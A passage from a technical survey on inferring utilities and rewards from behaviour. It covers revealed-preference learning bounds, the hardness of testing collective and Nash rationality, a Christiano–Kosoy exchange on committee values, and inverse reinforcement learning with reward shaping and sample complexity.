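Zadimoghaddam and Roth make the required sample size feasible by allowing far fewer utility functions. They start with linear functions, which value a bundle at v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ, where n is now the number of goods. The shop has one unit of each good and sells fractions, so the shopper buys in order of value per dollar. To predict a purchase, the observer only needs to know whether vᵢ/vⱼ is above or below pᵢ/pⱼ for each pair of goods i and j that the shopper will buy in different quantities.

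Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each pair of goods i and j, start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of infinity on vᵢ/vⱼ.
2. After each purchase, check every pair. If the shopper bought more of i than of j, then i offered at least as much value per dollar, so vᵢ/vⱼ is at least pᵢ/pⱼ. Raise the lower bound to pᵢ/pⱼ if it was below that. If the shopper bought more of j, reduce the upper bound in the same way.
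3. To predict a new purchase, pick any values whose ratios lie within all the bounds, and compute the best bundle for those values.

Suppose a cheese is worth 1.5 times as much to the shopper as a loaf, and the shop has one of each. On Monday both cost $2, and the shopper has $3 and buys the whole cheese and half the loaf. The observer infers that the ratio of the cheese's value to the loaf's is at least 1. On Tuesday the cheese costs $4 and the loaf $2, and the shopper spends $3 on the whole loaf and a quarter of the cheese, so the ratio is at most 2. The observer can now predict the purchase whenever the price ratio is below 1 or above 2. At a price ratio of 1.2 the observer might predict wrongly, but the purchase will raise the lower bound to 1.2. This resembles the search for tea's number in the drinks example, except that market prices set the dividing points and the observer can't choose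 them.

For each pair of goods, we can bound the number of observations using a zone of price ratios just below the true value ratio. The zone is wide enough that, with probability δ/n², a random day's price ratio falls in it and the shopper buys unequal amounts of the two goods. A single such day moves the lower bound into the zone. The probability that m days include none is (1 − δ/n²)ᵐ, which is at most δ/n² when m = n² ln(n²/δ)/δ. The same reasoning applies to a zone above the true ratio. Over all pairs, the probability that some bound is still outside its zone is at most δ. If every bound is inside its zone, the observer can err only on days that fall in one of the zones, and these also have a total probability of at most δ.

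With n = 10 and δ = 0.1, m is 100 × ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 6,900. The published theorem gives m as O(n² ln(n²/δ)/δ), which leaves the constant factor unspecified, but the argument works with a constant of 1. Someone who makes one purchase a day would take nearly 19 years to make 6,900.

The method extends to separable concave utilities, where each good has its own curve of diminishing returns and a bundle's utility is the sum over its goods. Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume a limit on how sharply the curves bend, divide each curve into k steps, and keep bounds on the ratios between slopes. The n in the formula then becomes n(k + 2). With ten goods and ten steps, the number rises to about 1.7 million. The predicted bundle is also only approximately as good as the real one.

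### Fewer observations and more classes

Zadimoghaddam and Roth knew only that linear utilities need at least about n observations, and asked what the true number was. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) showed in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* that about n/δ observations are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. For ten goods and δ = 0.1, their formula gives about 250 observations, compared with 6,900 from the earlier formula, but their theorem, unlike the earlier one, does not specify the constant.

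Their algorithm looks for values under which each observed purchase is worth more than every rival bundle by a clear margin. Only bundles that use up the budget and contain at most one partly bought good count as rivals. There can still be exponentially many, but the algorithm only has to check the best one, which it can find in about n steps. It needs less data because about n of the observations determine the whole hypothesis, and the remaining observations serve as a test, which the hypothesis has already passed.

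Balcan and colleagues also studied other standard classes, and the case where the observer can choose the prices. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and b is the number of bits in each parameter.

| Utility function | Observations with random budgets | Observations with chosen prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | n/δ | bn |
| Separable, with up to k straight segments per good | kn/δ, if the observer knows the segment lengths | bkn |
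| Constant elasticity of substitution | n/δ, if the observer knows the elasticity | A constant number |
| Fixed proportions | A constant number | A constant number |

The last class is the easiest because someone who wants goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe, always buys them in those proportions. An observer who sets the prices can recover each of these functions exactly, but for the linear and separable ones this requires the parameters to have finitely many digits. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization*, which studies a merchant who sets prices for a returning customer with a linear utility function, explains that some such assumption is necessary because two almost identical linear functions can lead to very different purchases. If a cheese costs between 1.5 and 1.5001 times as much as a loaf, a shopper who values the cheese at 1.5 loaves buys the loaf first,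 and one who values it at 1.5001 loaves buys the cheese first.

Predicting a shopper who makes mistakes doesn't require much more data. If some linear function predicts the shopper correctly on all but a share η of days, the observer can find one that errs on at most a share η + ε. This result, from Balcan and colleagues, covers only the number of observations needed and doesn't provide an efficient algorithm.

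For divisible goods, linear utilities preserve tractability in both senses. The inferred function is linear, so buying the goods with the most value per dollar first maximises it. An assistant that is unsure of the values can put the candidates on a common scale and average them. A bundle's worth is linear in the values, so its expected worth is its worth at the average values. For any given observations, the total utility function is therefore linear too. The bounds on the ratios confine the values to a convex region, which polynomial-time algorithms can sample from. So if the assistant considers all the values in the region equally likely, it can estimate the average quickly.

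### From predicting purchases to acting on them

All these guarantees for random budgets apply only to budgets drawn from the distribution that produced the data. Suppose a cheese in the local shop always costs either less than one loaf or more than two. The observer will soon predict every purchase there without knowing whether a cheese is worth 1.1 loaves or 1.9. An assistant that used the same hypothesis to trade for the shopper in another shop could easily choose badly.

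Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, describe another way an observer can predict choices without finding the utility function. Even when only one utility function of a given form fits an agent's preferences, an observer can fit larger and larger sets of choices with functions that never approach the right one. They prove that this cannot happen in many standard models of choice among uncertain sums of money, provided the observer's data determine the agent's preferences and the agent always prefers more money.

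One way to prepare for unfamiliar menus is to drop the assumption that budgets are random. In *Learning from Rational Behavior*, Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues (2015) let an adversary choose the feasible bundles each day, and they count the observer's mistakes. For linear utilities, they give an algorithm whose running time and total number of mistakes are both polynomial in the number of goods. The number of digits in the values must be limited, because otherwise the adversary could keep choosing price ratios inside the observer's remaining range of uncertainty, and the mistakes would never end.

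But a late mistake does the shopper little harm, because by then the observer knows the value of a cheese to within a narrow range, such as 1.49 to 1.51 loaves. Researchers studying online inverse linear optimisation therefore measure regret, the total utility lost through wrong recommendations. In each round, the learner sees a set of options and recommends one, and the agent then reveals its own best option.

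The earliest methods had a regret of about √T after T rounds. Later ones reduced it to about n ln T, where n is the number of features that describe an option, but their updates took longer as the rounds went on. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same bound with updates that don't slow down. It also shows that if the agent's choices fall short of the best by a total of Δ, the bound on regret relative to those choices grows by only about √(Δ n ln T).

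Since then, researchers have removed the dependence on T. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reports that Cai and colleagues achieved a regret proportional to n over any number of rounds, and then proves a bound proportional to √n, the best possible rate. The new bound is so far of theoretical interest because its constant is 2²¹, or about two million, while the regret in any round is at most 2 on the paper's scale. With ten features, it therefore guarantees nothing for the first three million rounds. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the √n rate.

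Of these two methods, only Cai and colleagues' gives the observer a utility function to pass on. Their learner chooses a utility function before it sees the options, then recommends whatever maximises it. Each round takes one such maximisation and about n² arithmetic operations, so inference adds little to the computation needed to act. Sakaue's learner compares the options in pairs and draws a recommendation at random, and there may be no utility function fixed in advance that explains its recommendations.

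### Shoppers who solve hard problems

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that for every consistent record of purchases, there is an easily maximised utility function that fits it. Zadimoghaddam and Roth reply that such a function may be useless for prediction. They argue that its description is as long as the data behind it, so it tends to overfit. They also argue, as mentioned earlier, that an easily maximised function û cannot predict every purchase of a shopper whose own utility function u is intractable.

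If û predicted every purchase, building û into the program that maximises it would give a small circuit (a short fixed computation for inputs of a given length) that finds a best bundle for u from prices and a budget. But if u is intractable, no such circuit should exist.

The argument refers to circuits because û came from the purchases of someone who could solve hard problems, so û may contain information that no fast algorithm could have computed from scratch. The argument therefore assumes that NP-hard problems have no small circuits, even if each circuit can contain arbitrary precomputed information. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. The argument also requires a family of shoppers with ever more goods, because "small" means polynomial in the length of the input.

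As stated, the argument requires û to be right about every budget, but δ-learning allows errors on a fraction δ of draws. Gilboa's gadget shopper might usually have either plenty of money or far too little. An easy function could then predict most purchases even if it failed on every hard budget.

The argument still works against a method that has to succeed for every distribution, because some distributions consist mostly of hard budgets. Suppose that for every distribution some small circuit finds a best bundle on 90% of draws. By the minimax theorem, there is then a modest collection of these circuits in which at least one is correct for each budget. If u is easy to evaluate, running them all and keeping the best affordable bundle gives a small circuit for the original problem, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard. So no efficient method with easily maximised hypotheses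 can learn such a u in every market, although one might succeed in a particular market.

A more questionable assumption is that the shopper finds the best bundle when the budget is hard. A shopper with limited computing time has to settle for whatever a quick procedure finds, and that procedure is itself a small circuit that predicts the purchases. An easy û might predict this shopper perfectly, but it would then describe the procedure, including every purchase that is suboptimal under u. Camara's results suggest that there may also be no useful û, since the choices of a good fast procedure may fit no utility function except trivial ones. The argument therefore applies only to agents that can solve problems no small circuit can, perhaps because they have far more time. It also concerns only whether a good hypothesis exists. Even if a small circuit exists, the observer may have no feasible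 way to find it.

Balcan and colleagues show that about n/δ purchases are still enough to learn linear utilities when goods can only be bought whole. But predicting a purchase from the learned values now means solving a knapsack problem. The inferred function belongs to the same class as the shopper's own and can be just as hard to maximise. If the shopper maximises exactly, then by the circuit argument no easier function can replace it in every market. An assistant that only needs to come within 1% of the best bundle can use a fast approximation algorithm for knapsack problems. Approximation does not help with the gadget shopper, because that shopper's utility is always 0 or 1.

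## Households, committees and games: inferring utilities behind joint behaviour

So far the shopper has been one person with one utility function. But many shopping records come from households, and a couple's joint purchases can look inconsistent even when each partner has stable preferences.

Weeks 3 and 4 of the bread and cheese example violated GARP, the consistency test for a single shopper. In week 3 a loaf cost $3 and a cheese $1, and the shopper bought two loaves and six cheeses. In week 4 both cost $1, and the shopper bought one loaf and eight cheeses. These purchases could still come from two consistent people if the shopper was buying for Ann, who eats only bread, and Ben, who eats only cheese. The shopper spent $6 on Ann in week 3 and $1 in week 4, so her week 4 share could not have bought two loaves. Ben's share was $6 in week 3 and $8 in week 4, so his week 3 share could not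 have bought eight cheeses. Neither partner's choices contain a loop. Their joint purchases look inconsistent because the couple divided the money equally in week 3 but spent most of it on Ben in week 4.

### A couple's shopping

In 1988 Pierre-André Chiappori, Patricia Apps and Ray Rees proposed the collective model of the household. Each partner has a utility function, and the two bargain to reach a Pareto-efficient division, meaning that no other division they could afford would make one better off without making the other worse off. The model doesn't specify how they bargain, and it lets the balance of power shift between shopping trips.

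*Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues, 2015) studies how to test this model when the observer sees prices and the household's total purchases, but not who consumed what. The data are collectively rationalisable if every basket can be split between the partners so that each partner's own record satisfies GARP.

This is a weak test. Any two trips pass it, because the observer can suppose that Ann consumed everything from the first and Ben everything from the second. But three trips can fail. Suppose a shop sells wine, ham and coffee. On each trip, a different one of these costs $10 and the other two cost $1 each, and the couple buys one unit of the expensive good and nothing else. Each time, at least one partner consumes half or more of the purchase, worth at least $5, when their share of either of the other purchases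 would have cost at most $1. With three trips and two partners, the same partner must do this at least twice, and those two choices contradict each other.

Researchers strengthen the test with whatever they know about individual consumption, such as which clothes belong to whom. An observer who knew that the couple in the first example had shared every basket equally would find that both partners' records violate GARP.

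An observer who knew every split would need only two ordinary GARP tests, which are fast. Talla Nobibon and colleagues prove that without the splits the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. They also mention a simpler model in which one partner or the other decides each purchase alone. Rahul Deb had already shown that testing this model is NP-complete. The observer has to sort the trips into two piles that each satisfy GARP, and there are over 500 million ways to sort 30 trips.

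In the full model, the observer must instead attribute each revealed preference to Ann, Ben or both, because if the household could have afforded another trip's basket, at least one partner could have afforded their own share of it. The attributions must not give either partner a contradictory loop of preferences. Once the observer has fixed them all, a linear program can look for splits that produce them, but the number of possible attributions grows exponentially.

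The attributions also constrain each other. Suppose that on some trip the couple could have afforded two other baskets, A and B, together. If Ann prefers her share of A to what she got on that trip, then what she got must have cost no more than A. That left Ben with enough to buy all of B, so he must prefer what he got to his share of B.

The proof starts from a problem that Talla Nobibon and Spieksma showed to be NP-complete in 2010, and that consists only of such rules for attributing preferences. It turns this problem into shopping data by giving each trip its own good, which costs $1 on that trip while every other good costs almost nothing. A basket's cost on a given trip then depends almost entirely on how much of that trip's good it contains, so the right quantities can produce any table of costs the proof requires. Because this construction uses as many goods as trips, it doesn't settle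 whether the problem is hard with only a few goods.

In practice, Talla Nobibon and colleagues used integer programming to solve all their instances with up to 120 trips within ten minutes. A heuristic search handled up to 300 trips within half an hour. In one set of experiments it missed only 28 of 10,724 consistent data sets, but it can't prove that no split exists. By comparison, the test for a single consumer is feasible with 10,000 purchases.

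Once the observer has found a split, it is easy to compute a utility function for each partner using Afriat's formula. If goods are divisible, maximising a weighted sum of the two functions on a shared budget is a linear program. So inference can again produce an objective that is easy to maximise, but here the inference is hard.

Engineers ask similar questions about machines. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) consider how to detect from noisy measurements whether a group of drones is coordinating efficiently.

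### Players who choose separately

Many groups don't bargain, and each member may instead do what is best for them given what the others are doing. When every member does this, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, considers an observer who knows which strategies were open to each player and which they played, but not how much they valued the results. If a game has several equilibria, he assumes that the observer sees all of them. The observations are Nash rationalisable if some set of preferences makes the combinations of strategies observed in each game exactly that game's equilibria.

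A combination that the players chose is easy to interpret, since no player wanted to switch. For one they did not choose, the observer knows only that at least one player wanted to switch, not who or to what. Galambos gives an example with four games, in which the players (here Ann and Ben) have the following options:

| Game | Ann's options | Ben's options | What they play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up, Down | Left, Middle | Down, Left |
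| 2 | Up, Down | Middle, Right | Up, Right |
| 3 | Up | Left, Middle | Up, Middle |
| 4 | Down | Middle, Right | Down, Middle |

In game 1, Up and Middle is not an equilibrium. Game 3 shows that Ben would not have deviated from it, so Ann must prefer Down to Up when Ben plays Middle. In game 2, Down and Middle is not an equilibrium. Game 4 shows that Ben would not have deviated from that either, so Ann must prefer Up to Down when Ben plays Middle. No preferences satisfy both conditions, even though neither player's choices reveal a loop.

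With larger games, the observer must answer many questions about who wanted to switch, and the answers depend on one another. Galambos uses these games to encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether variables can be made true or false so that every clause on a list holds. For each clause, he builds a game with one unplayed combination, where the possible reasons for switching correspond to the three ways to satisfy the clause. Additional games ensure that no variable is both true and false. Testing for Nash rationalisability is therefore NP-complete, even with only two players.

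The problem becomes easy if the observer also sees what each player does when the others have no choice. In the example, the missing observation is Ann's choice between Up and Down when Ben can only play Middle. Galambos proves that if the data include all such choices, one condition is enough: the players must be seen to play any combination that each player's choices reveal to be at least as good as anything that player could switch to alone. An observer can check this in polynomial time.

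The hardness also depends on requiring the observed combinations to be *exactly* the equilibria. If the observer asks only whether each observed combination could be an equilibrium, the unplayed ones provide no information, and checking each player's revealed preferences for loops is enough. This test is fast but can't detect the contradiction in the example.

Galambos also concludes that, unless P = NP, no axiom like GARP can characterise Nash rationalisability in general. GARP can be stated by referring only to individual purchases and chains of revealed preferences between them, and a theorem in logic implies that any condition of this form can be checked in polynomial time. If such a condition characterised Nash rationalisability, it would provide a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The definition of Nash rationalisability begins with "there exist preferences such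 that", which refers to entire rankings and gives the observer no quick way to find them. *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory* (Galambos, 2019) extends this connection, between the language an axiom requires and the difficulty of testing it, to theories of choice more generally.

### Treating a committee as one agent

To act on behalf of a group, an observer might need to infer only one utility function for the whole group, rather than one for each member. In their 2016 exchange, Christiano asked Kosoy how her approach to inferring values would handle a committee, where the right answer seems to be the result of bargaining among the members. She replied with a geometric argument.

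Suppose first that a single agent's policy leads to a probability distribution μ* over outcomes. Let M be the set of all distributions the agent could have brought about. The utility functions that make the policy optimal are

C(μ*) = {u : E_μ*[u] ≥ E_ν[u] for every ν in M}.

If two functions are in this set, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either, which makes the set a convex cone. Kosoy's observer picks a function from the middle of the cone, which is one of several possible rules. The cone generally narrows as the game becomes more complex, so the chosen function gets closer to the agent's own.

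Suppose that several members with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ agree on a Pareto-efficient policy. Then there are non-negative weights c₁, …, cₙ, adding up to 1, for which c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ lies in the cone. With two members, we can plot every distribution in M as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. The points form a convex region because the committee can randomise between policies. An efficient policy lies on the upper right edge of this region, so some straight line through it has the whole region on one side. The slope of this line gives the weights.

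For example, suppose Ann and Ben sit on a town committee that can build one of three things:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Library | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Pool | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The committee chooses the library. This is efficient, since tossing a coin between the park and the pool would give each member only 5. If Ann's weight is c and Ben's is 1 − c, the park scores 10c, the library 6 + c and the pool 10 − 10c. The library scores highest when c is between about 0.36 and 0.67.

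An observer who treats the committee as one agent learns only that the library is at least as good as the park and the pool. The middle of the cone ranks the library first and the park and the pool equal. This is the sum with equal weights, apart from a constant and a change of scale. If the committee's policy also includes building the park when the library site is unavailable, Ann's weight must be at least 0.5, and the cone narrows.

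Kosoy's argument requires the committee to settle on one policy for all contingencies, which fixes the weights. The couple buying bread and cheese effectively changed the weights between weeks. Each week's division could be efficient, but no fixed weighted sum fits both weeks.

Even fixed weights may not lead to the bargain the members would strike in a new situation. Suppose an assistant acting on the inferred function finds a way to build a stadium worth 12 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If Ann's weight is above 0.5, the stadium has a higher weighted sum than the library. But if both members get 0 without an agreement, John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the members' gains, would keep the library, because 7 × 6 is more than 12 × 1. Kosoy noted that her method guarantees a Pareto-efficient result in the larger set of options but doesn't reproduce Nash bargaining there. She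 was unsure whether this was a serious flaw.

### When the committee has not reached an efficient compromise

Christiano objected that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. He agreed that rational agents would eventually act as if they were maximising some utility function, but thought that assuming they already did so avoided the hard part of the problem.

Suppose Ann and Ben can't agree and toss a coin between the park and the pool, although both would prefer the library to the coin toss. An observer who assumes that this policy is optimal must conclude that the park and the pool are equally good and that the library is no better. No weighted sum of the members' utilities gives this ranking, because only equal weights make the park and the pool equal, and then the library scores highest.

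Christiano's own proposal was to let the members finish reflecting. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had defined a goal as whatever a person would write down after deliberating for a very long time in a simulated environment. He considered this goal "not terrible", though not an adequate solution to controlling AI. The approach requires predictions about how people would reflect, but no theory of what makes an agent rational. He did not see how an observer could recover a compromise from a committee's actual decisions without first working out how the members would reflect.

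Kosoy answered that inference, done properly, would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone specifying the conditions for that deliberation. She saw no difference in principle between an imperfect committee and an imperfect individual. In her model, an agent makes mistakes because it has limited computing power and starts with mistaken beliefs about what follows from what. The observer infers these beliefs together with the utility function.

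She gave the example of a patient who is 90% sure that homeopathy works. A controlled trial favours conventional medicine, but the patient needs time to realise that the trial settles the question. The patient takes the homeopathic pill when rushed and the conventional one after thinking it over. A utility function that rewards taking whichever pill works explains both choices. The observer can therefore infer that the patient would want the conventional pill, even if most of the observed choices were rushed.

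Similarly, if Ann and Ben toss a coin in short meetings but choose the library in long ones, the observer could attribute the coin toss to lack of time. This works only if more time leads them to a compromise, and if the long meetings appear in the data or the observer can predict them. Kosoy acknowledged that inferring beliefs and utilities together risks overfitting. She also said Christiano had persuaded her that hypothetical deliberation might be a viable way to define preferences over actions.

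More time may not help if the compromise is hard to compute. In the earlier example, the lamp costs $6 and is worth 7, and the two chairs cost $5 each and are worth 5 each. Suppose Ann wants the most valuable furniture regardless of cost, while Ben cares only that the committee spends no more than $10. Both utility functions are easy to maximise, because Ann would buy everything and Ben would be happy to buy nothing. But the only efficient purchase within Ben's limit is the two chairs, and with many goods, finding such a purchase is the knapsack problem.

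If Ben's weight is large enough, maximising the weighted sum means solving the same problem. The utility function inferred from a group's behaviour can therefore be NP-hard to maximise even when each member's own function is easy to maximise. Linear utility functions over divisible goods avoid this, because any weighted sum of them is also linear.

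## Rewards in sequential decisions: inference is cheap in small worlds but does not fix the reward

A shopper's purchase this week rarely changes what the shop offers next week, but each action a driver or robot takes helps determine the situation for the next choice. Such an agent may accept a bad step now for better ones later, so an observer can't treat each action as a separate choice from a menu.

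The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′|s, a) that this action leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

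The value V(s) of a state is the largest expected sum the agent can achieve from there. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

One way to solve the equation is to start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeat. With S states and A actions, each pass takes about AS² operations, according to Rawat and Rust, and multiplies the error by at most γ. Maximising a reward function is therefore tractable whenever the states are few enough to list.

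### The rewards that fit a dog's behaviour

Suppose a dog moves between a garden and a kitchen. In each room it can stay or go to the other one. An observer sees that it always goes to the kitchen and then stays there. The reward function consists of four unknown numbers:

| | Stay | Go to the other room |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | a | b |
| Kitchen | c | d |

Let γ be ½. Staying in the kitchen for ever is worth c + c/2 + c/4 + …, or 2c. Starting from the garden, the dog's policy is worth b + ½ · 2c, or b + c. A policy is optimal if the agent can't gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. If the dog stayed in the garden for one extra step, it would get a + ½(b + c). If it left the kitchen once, it would get d + ½(b + c). Neither is an improvement as long as

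a ≤ (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the rewards that make a given policy optimal in any Markov decision process with finitely many states. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, so comparing the observed action with an alternative gives a linear inequality. With S states and A actions, a policy that picks one action in each state gives S(A − 1) inequalities, and linear programming can find, in polynomial time, rewards that satisfy them.

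The set of fitting rewards is easy to draw if the reward depends only on the room. Let g be the reward for being in the garden and k the reward for being in the kitchen, so that a = b = g and c = d = k. Both inequalities then become k ≥ g. On a graph with g on the horizontal axis and k on the vertical axis, the fitting set is the diagonal k = g and everything above it. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the general condition for such rewards: the average value of the next state must be at least as high under the observed action as under any other action.

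The zero reward always fits, as any constant utility function does. If all four rewards can vary, the set of rewards that fit the dog's behaviour still has four dimensions. The observer knows everything the dog would do in either room but can't determine any of the four rewards from it.

### Shaping

Much of this freedom has a simple form. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

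R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced this change in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping. The agent gets a bonus of γ times a state's potential when it enters the state, and loses the potential one step later. The two cancel after discounting, so over a whole lifetime only the initial loss of Φ(s₀) remains. That loss is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so shaping does not change how policies compare.

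Suppose the dog's true reward is 1 for staying in the kitchen and 0 for everything else. Here is the result of shaping it with a potential of 4 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | 0 | −2 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | −4 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the garden | 0 | 2 |

Both columns satisfy the two inequalities. Under the shaped reward, leaving the kitchen gives the dog a larger immediate reward than staying, but coming back carries a penalty of 4, so staying is still best.

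The true reward is sparse, with one nonzero entry, whereas the shaped reward has four. In a world of a thousand states and two actions, shaping can turn one nonzero entry into two thousand. Even if the true reward depends on one feature of the state, the shaped reward may need a separate number for every state. An observer who picks an arbitrary fitting reward will therefore usually lose any simple structure in the true reward. To preserve that structure, the observer must restrict the search to a class of rewards that have it.

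Shaping can also make a reward easier to maximise. Suppose the potential of each state equals its true value, 1 for the garden and 2 for the kitchen. The shaped reward is then 0 for both observed actions, −½ for staying in the garden and −1½ for leaving the kitchen. An agent that looks only one step ahead would act optimally, because the shaped reward includes the results of planning. This shaped reward is a version of the trivial fit that scores an agent for following its own policy.

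Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the characterisation of Ng and Russell in a form that separates the two sources of freedom. With discounting, it says that every fitting reward can be written as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − D(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and D is a penalty that is 0 for actions the agent takes and at least 0 for all others. The two terms containing V are shaping terms, with −V as the potential. So apart from shaping, a reward that fits the behaviour is a list of penalties for the actions the agent never takes, and we cannot infer the size of those penalties from the behaviour.

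None of this matters if the goal is only to match the agent's performance in the same environment. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward.

But it does matter when the environment changes. Suppose someone shuts the kitchen door while the dog is inside, so that trying to leave has no effect. Under the true reward, the dog should lie still and get 1 at every step, whereas under the shaped table it should push at the door forever, because the table gives 2 for trying to leave the kitchen. That 2 was calculated on the assumption that the action leads to the garden. An observer could avoid the error by making the shaping bonus depend on where the dog actually ends up, but would need to know which part of the reward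 is shaping.

### The cost of estimating the whole set

So far the observer has known the agent's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. In practice the observer has to estimate both from samples. Zhao and colleagues study how many samples are needed when the agent is optimal and the process runs in undiscounted episodes of H steps. Finding one reward that fits is trivial, so they seek the whole set of fitting rewards, through an estimate of the formula above that is accurate for every choice of V and D.

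Their algorithm for recorded data replaces the true transition probabilities and policy with observed frequencies. It then subtracts a penalty from each reward, which is larger for actions that are rare in the data. Without the penalty, a planner could choose to visit rarely observed states because their rewards were overestimated. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward never exceeds the true one, and the two give values within ε of each other under a policy that is optimal for the true reward, then a policy that is optimal for the estimate loses at most ε in true value.

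Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most about H⁴S²C/ε² episodes when ε is small, where C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that matter for the policy used to judge the result. The algorithm also runs in polynomial time. If the observer sees only sampled actions, the theorem also requires that every action the agent ever takes have at least some minimum probability, since the observer might otherwise miss a rare one.

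Except for an extra factor of S, this resembles the known rate for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, where the learner knows the reward and looks for a good policy. The extra factor arises because the estimate has to be right about all rewards at once. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is, in this sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H²SC · min(S, A)/ε² episodes. This lower bound matches their algorithm's dependence on S when there are at least as many actions as states. Most problems have far more states than actions, which leaves a gap between the lower bound and the algorithm's rate.

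When the data are complete recordings of the agent and accuracy matters only in the states it visits, about H³S²/ε² episodes are enough. Even with 100 states (S) and ten steps (H), that is about ten million episodes to get values right to within 1 (ε) on a scale from −10 to 10.

If the observer can instead explore the environment and ask what the agent would do in each state, the observer needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. This theorem applies only when the error ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ for 100 states, four actions and ten steps. Even an observer who would accept a larger error has to meet this limit to use the guarantee. The resulting number of episodes is polynomial but too large for anyone to collect.

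### Worlds with too many states to list

All these rates grow with the number of states, which often grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. Rawat and Rust report a proof that for continuous variables, the worst-case computation needed to solve the agent's problem grows exponentially with the number of variables for any algorithm.

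Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning get around this by assuming structure. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state and action. The number of samples needed to learn a good policy then depends on d and not on S. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that the same assumption does not make the fitting set learnable.

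The proof uses a one-step problem in which a courier serves S addresses and can reach each by road or by footpath. The reward for taking the footpath is 0, and the reward for taking the road is the same unknown number at every address. If the courier always takes the road, any number from 0 to 1 fits. If the courier takes the footpath to even one address, only 0 fits, because the two routes must then be equally good. An observer who has seen the courier take only roads can't tell which of these two sets is correct until they have checked every address, so S observations are necessary.

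The difficulty comes from treating every reward that doesn't fit perfectly as equally wrong. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how badly a reward fits by the amount the agent would be losing if that reward were the true one:

misfit(r) = (best possible expected total under r) − (the agent's expected total under r).

They illustrate this with someone who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a misfit of 0.01. If the muffin's reward is 0 instead, the misfit is 1. Neither reward is in the fitting set, but the first is clearly a better guess. For the courier with one exceptional address, a reward of 1 for taking the road has a misfit of only 1/S if all addresses are equally likely, so with a million addresses, an observer who overlooks the exception makes almost no error.

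The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without using a reward, to learn the transition probabilities well enough to plan for any reward. Given a proposed reward, it computes the best achievable total by planning and estimates the agent's total by averaging over the recorded episodes. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

The table compares the number of episodes needed to learn about the environment, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. CATY-IRL also needs a separate, polynomial number of recordings of the agent. In the last row, q measures how well the recorded data cover the environment.

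| Result | Task | Structure | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Estimate the fitting set by exploring, for very small ε | S listed states | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues | Measure misfit by exploring | S listed states | H³S²A/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues | Measure misfit by exploring | Linear, d features | H⁵d²/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues | Measure misfit from recorded data | S listed states | H⁴S/(qε²) |

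The rate for linear problems doesn't depend on the number of states. The rates stay the same if the agent falls short of the optimum by an amount within known limits, but agents whose mistakes are unknown pose a different problem.

However, CATY-IRL only evaluates rewards it is given, and the zero reward gets a perfect score. Each evaluation also requires solving the planning problem for that reward, so the method is feasible only for rewards that are tractable to maximise. When a short program describes the environment and no such structure is available, inference can be as hard as breaking a cipher.

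### Asking for a simple reward

To get a useful reward, the observer needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. One early rule picks the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the largest margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) traces this rule back to Ng and Russell.

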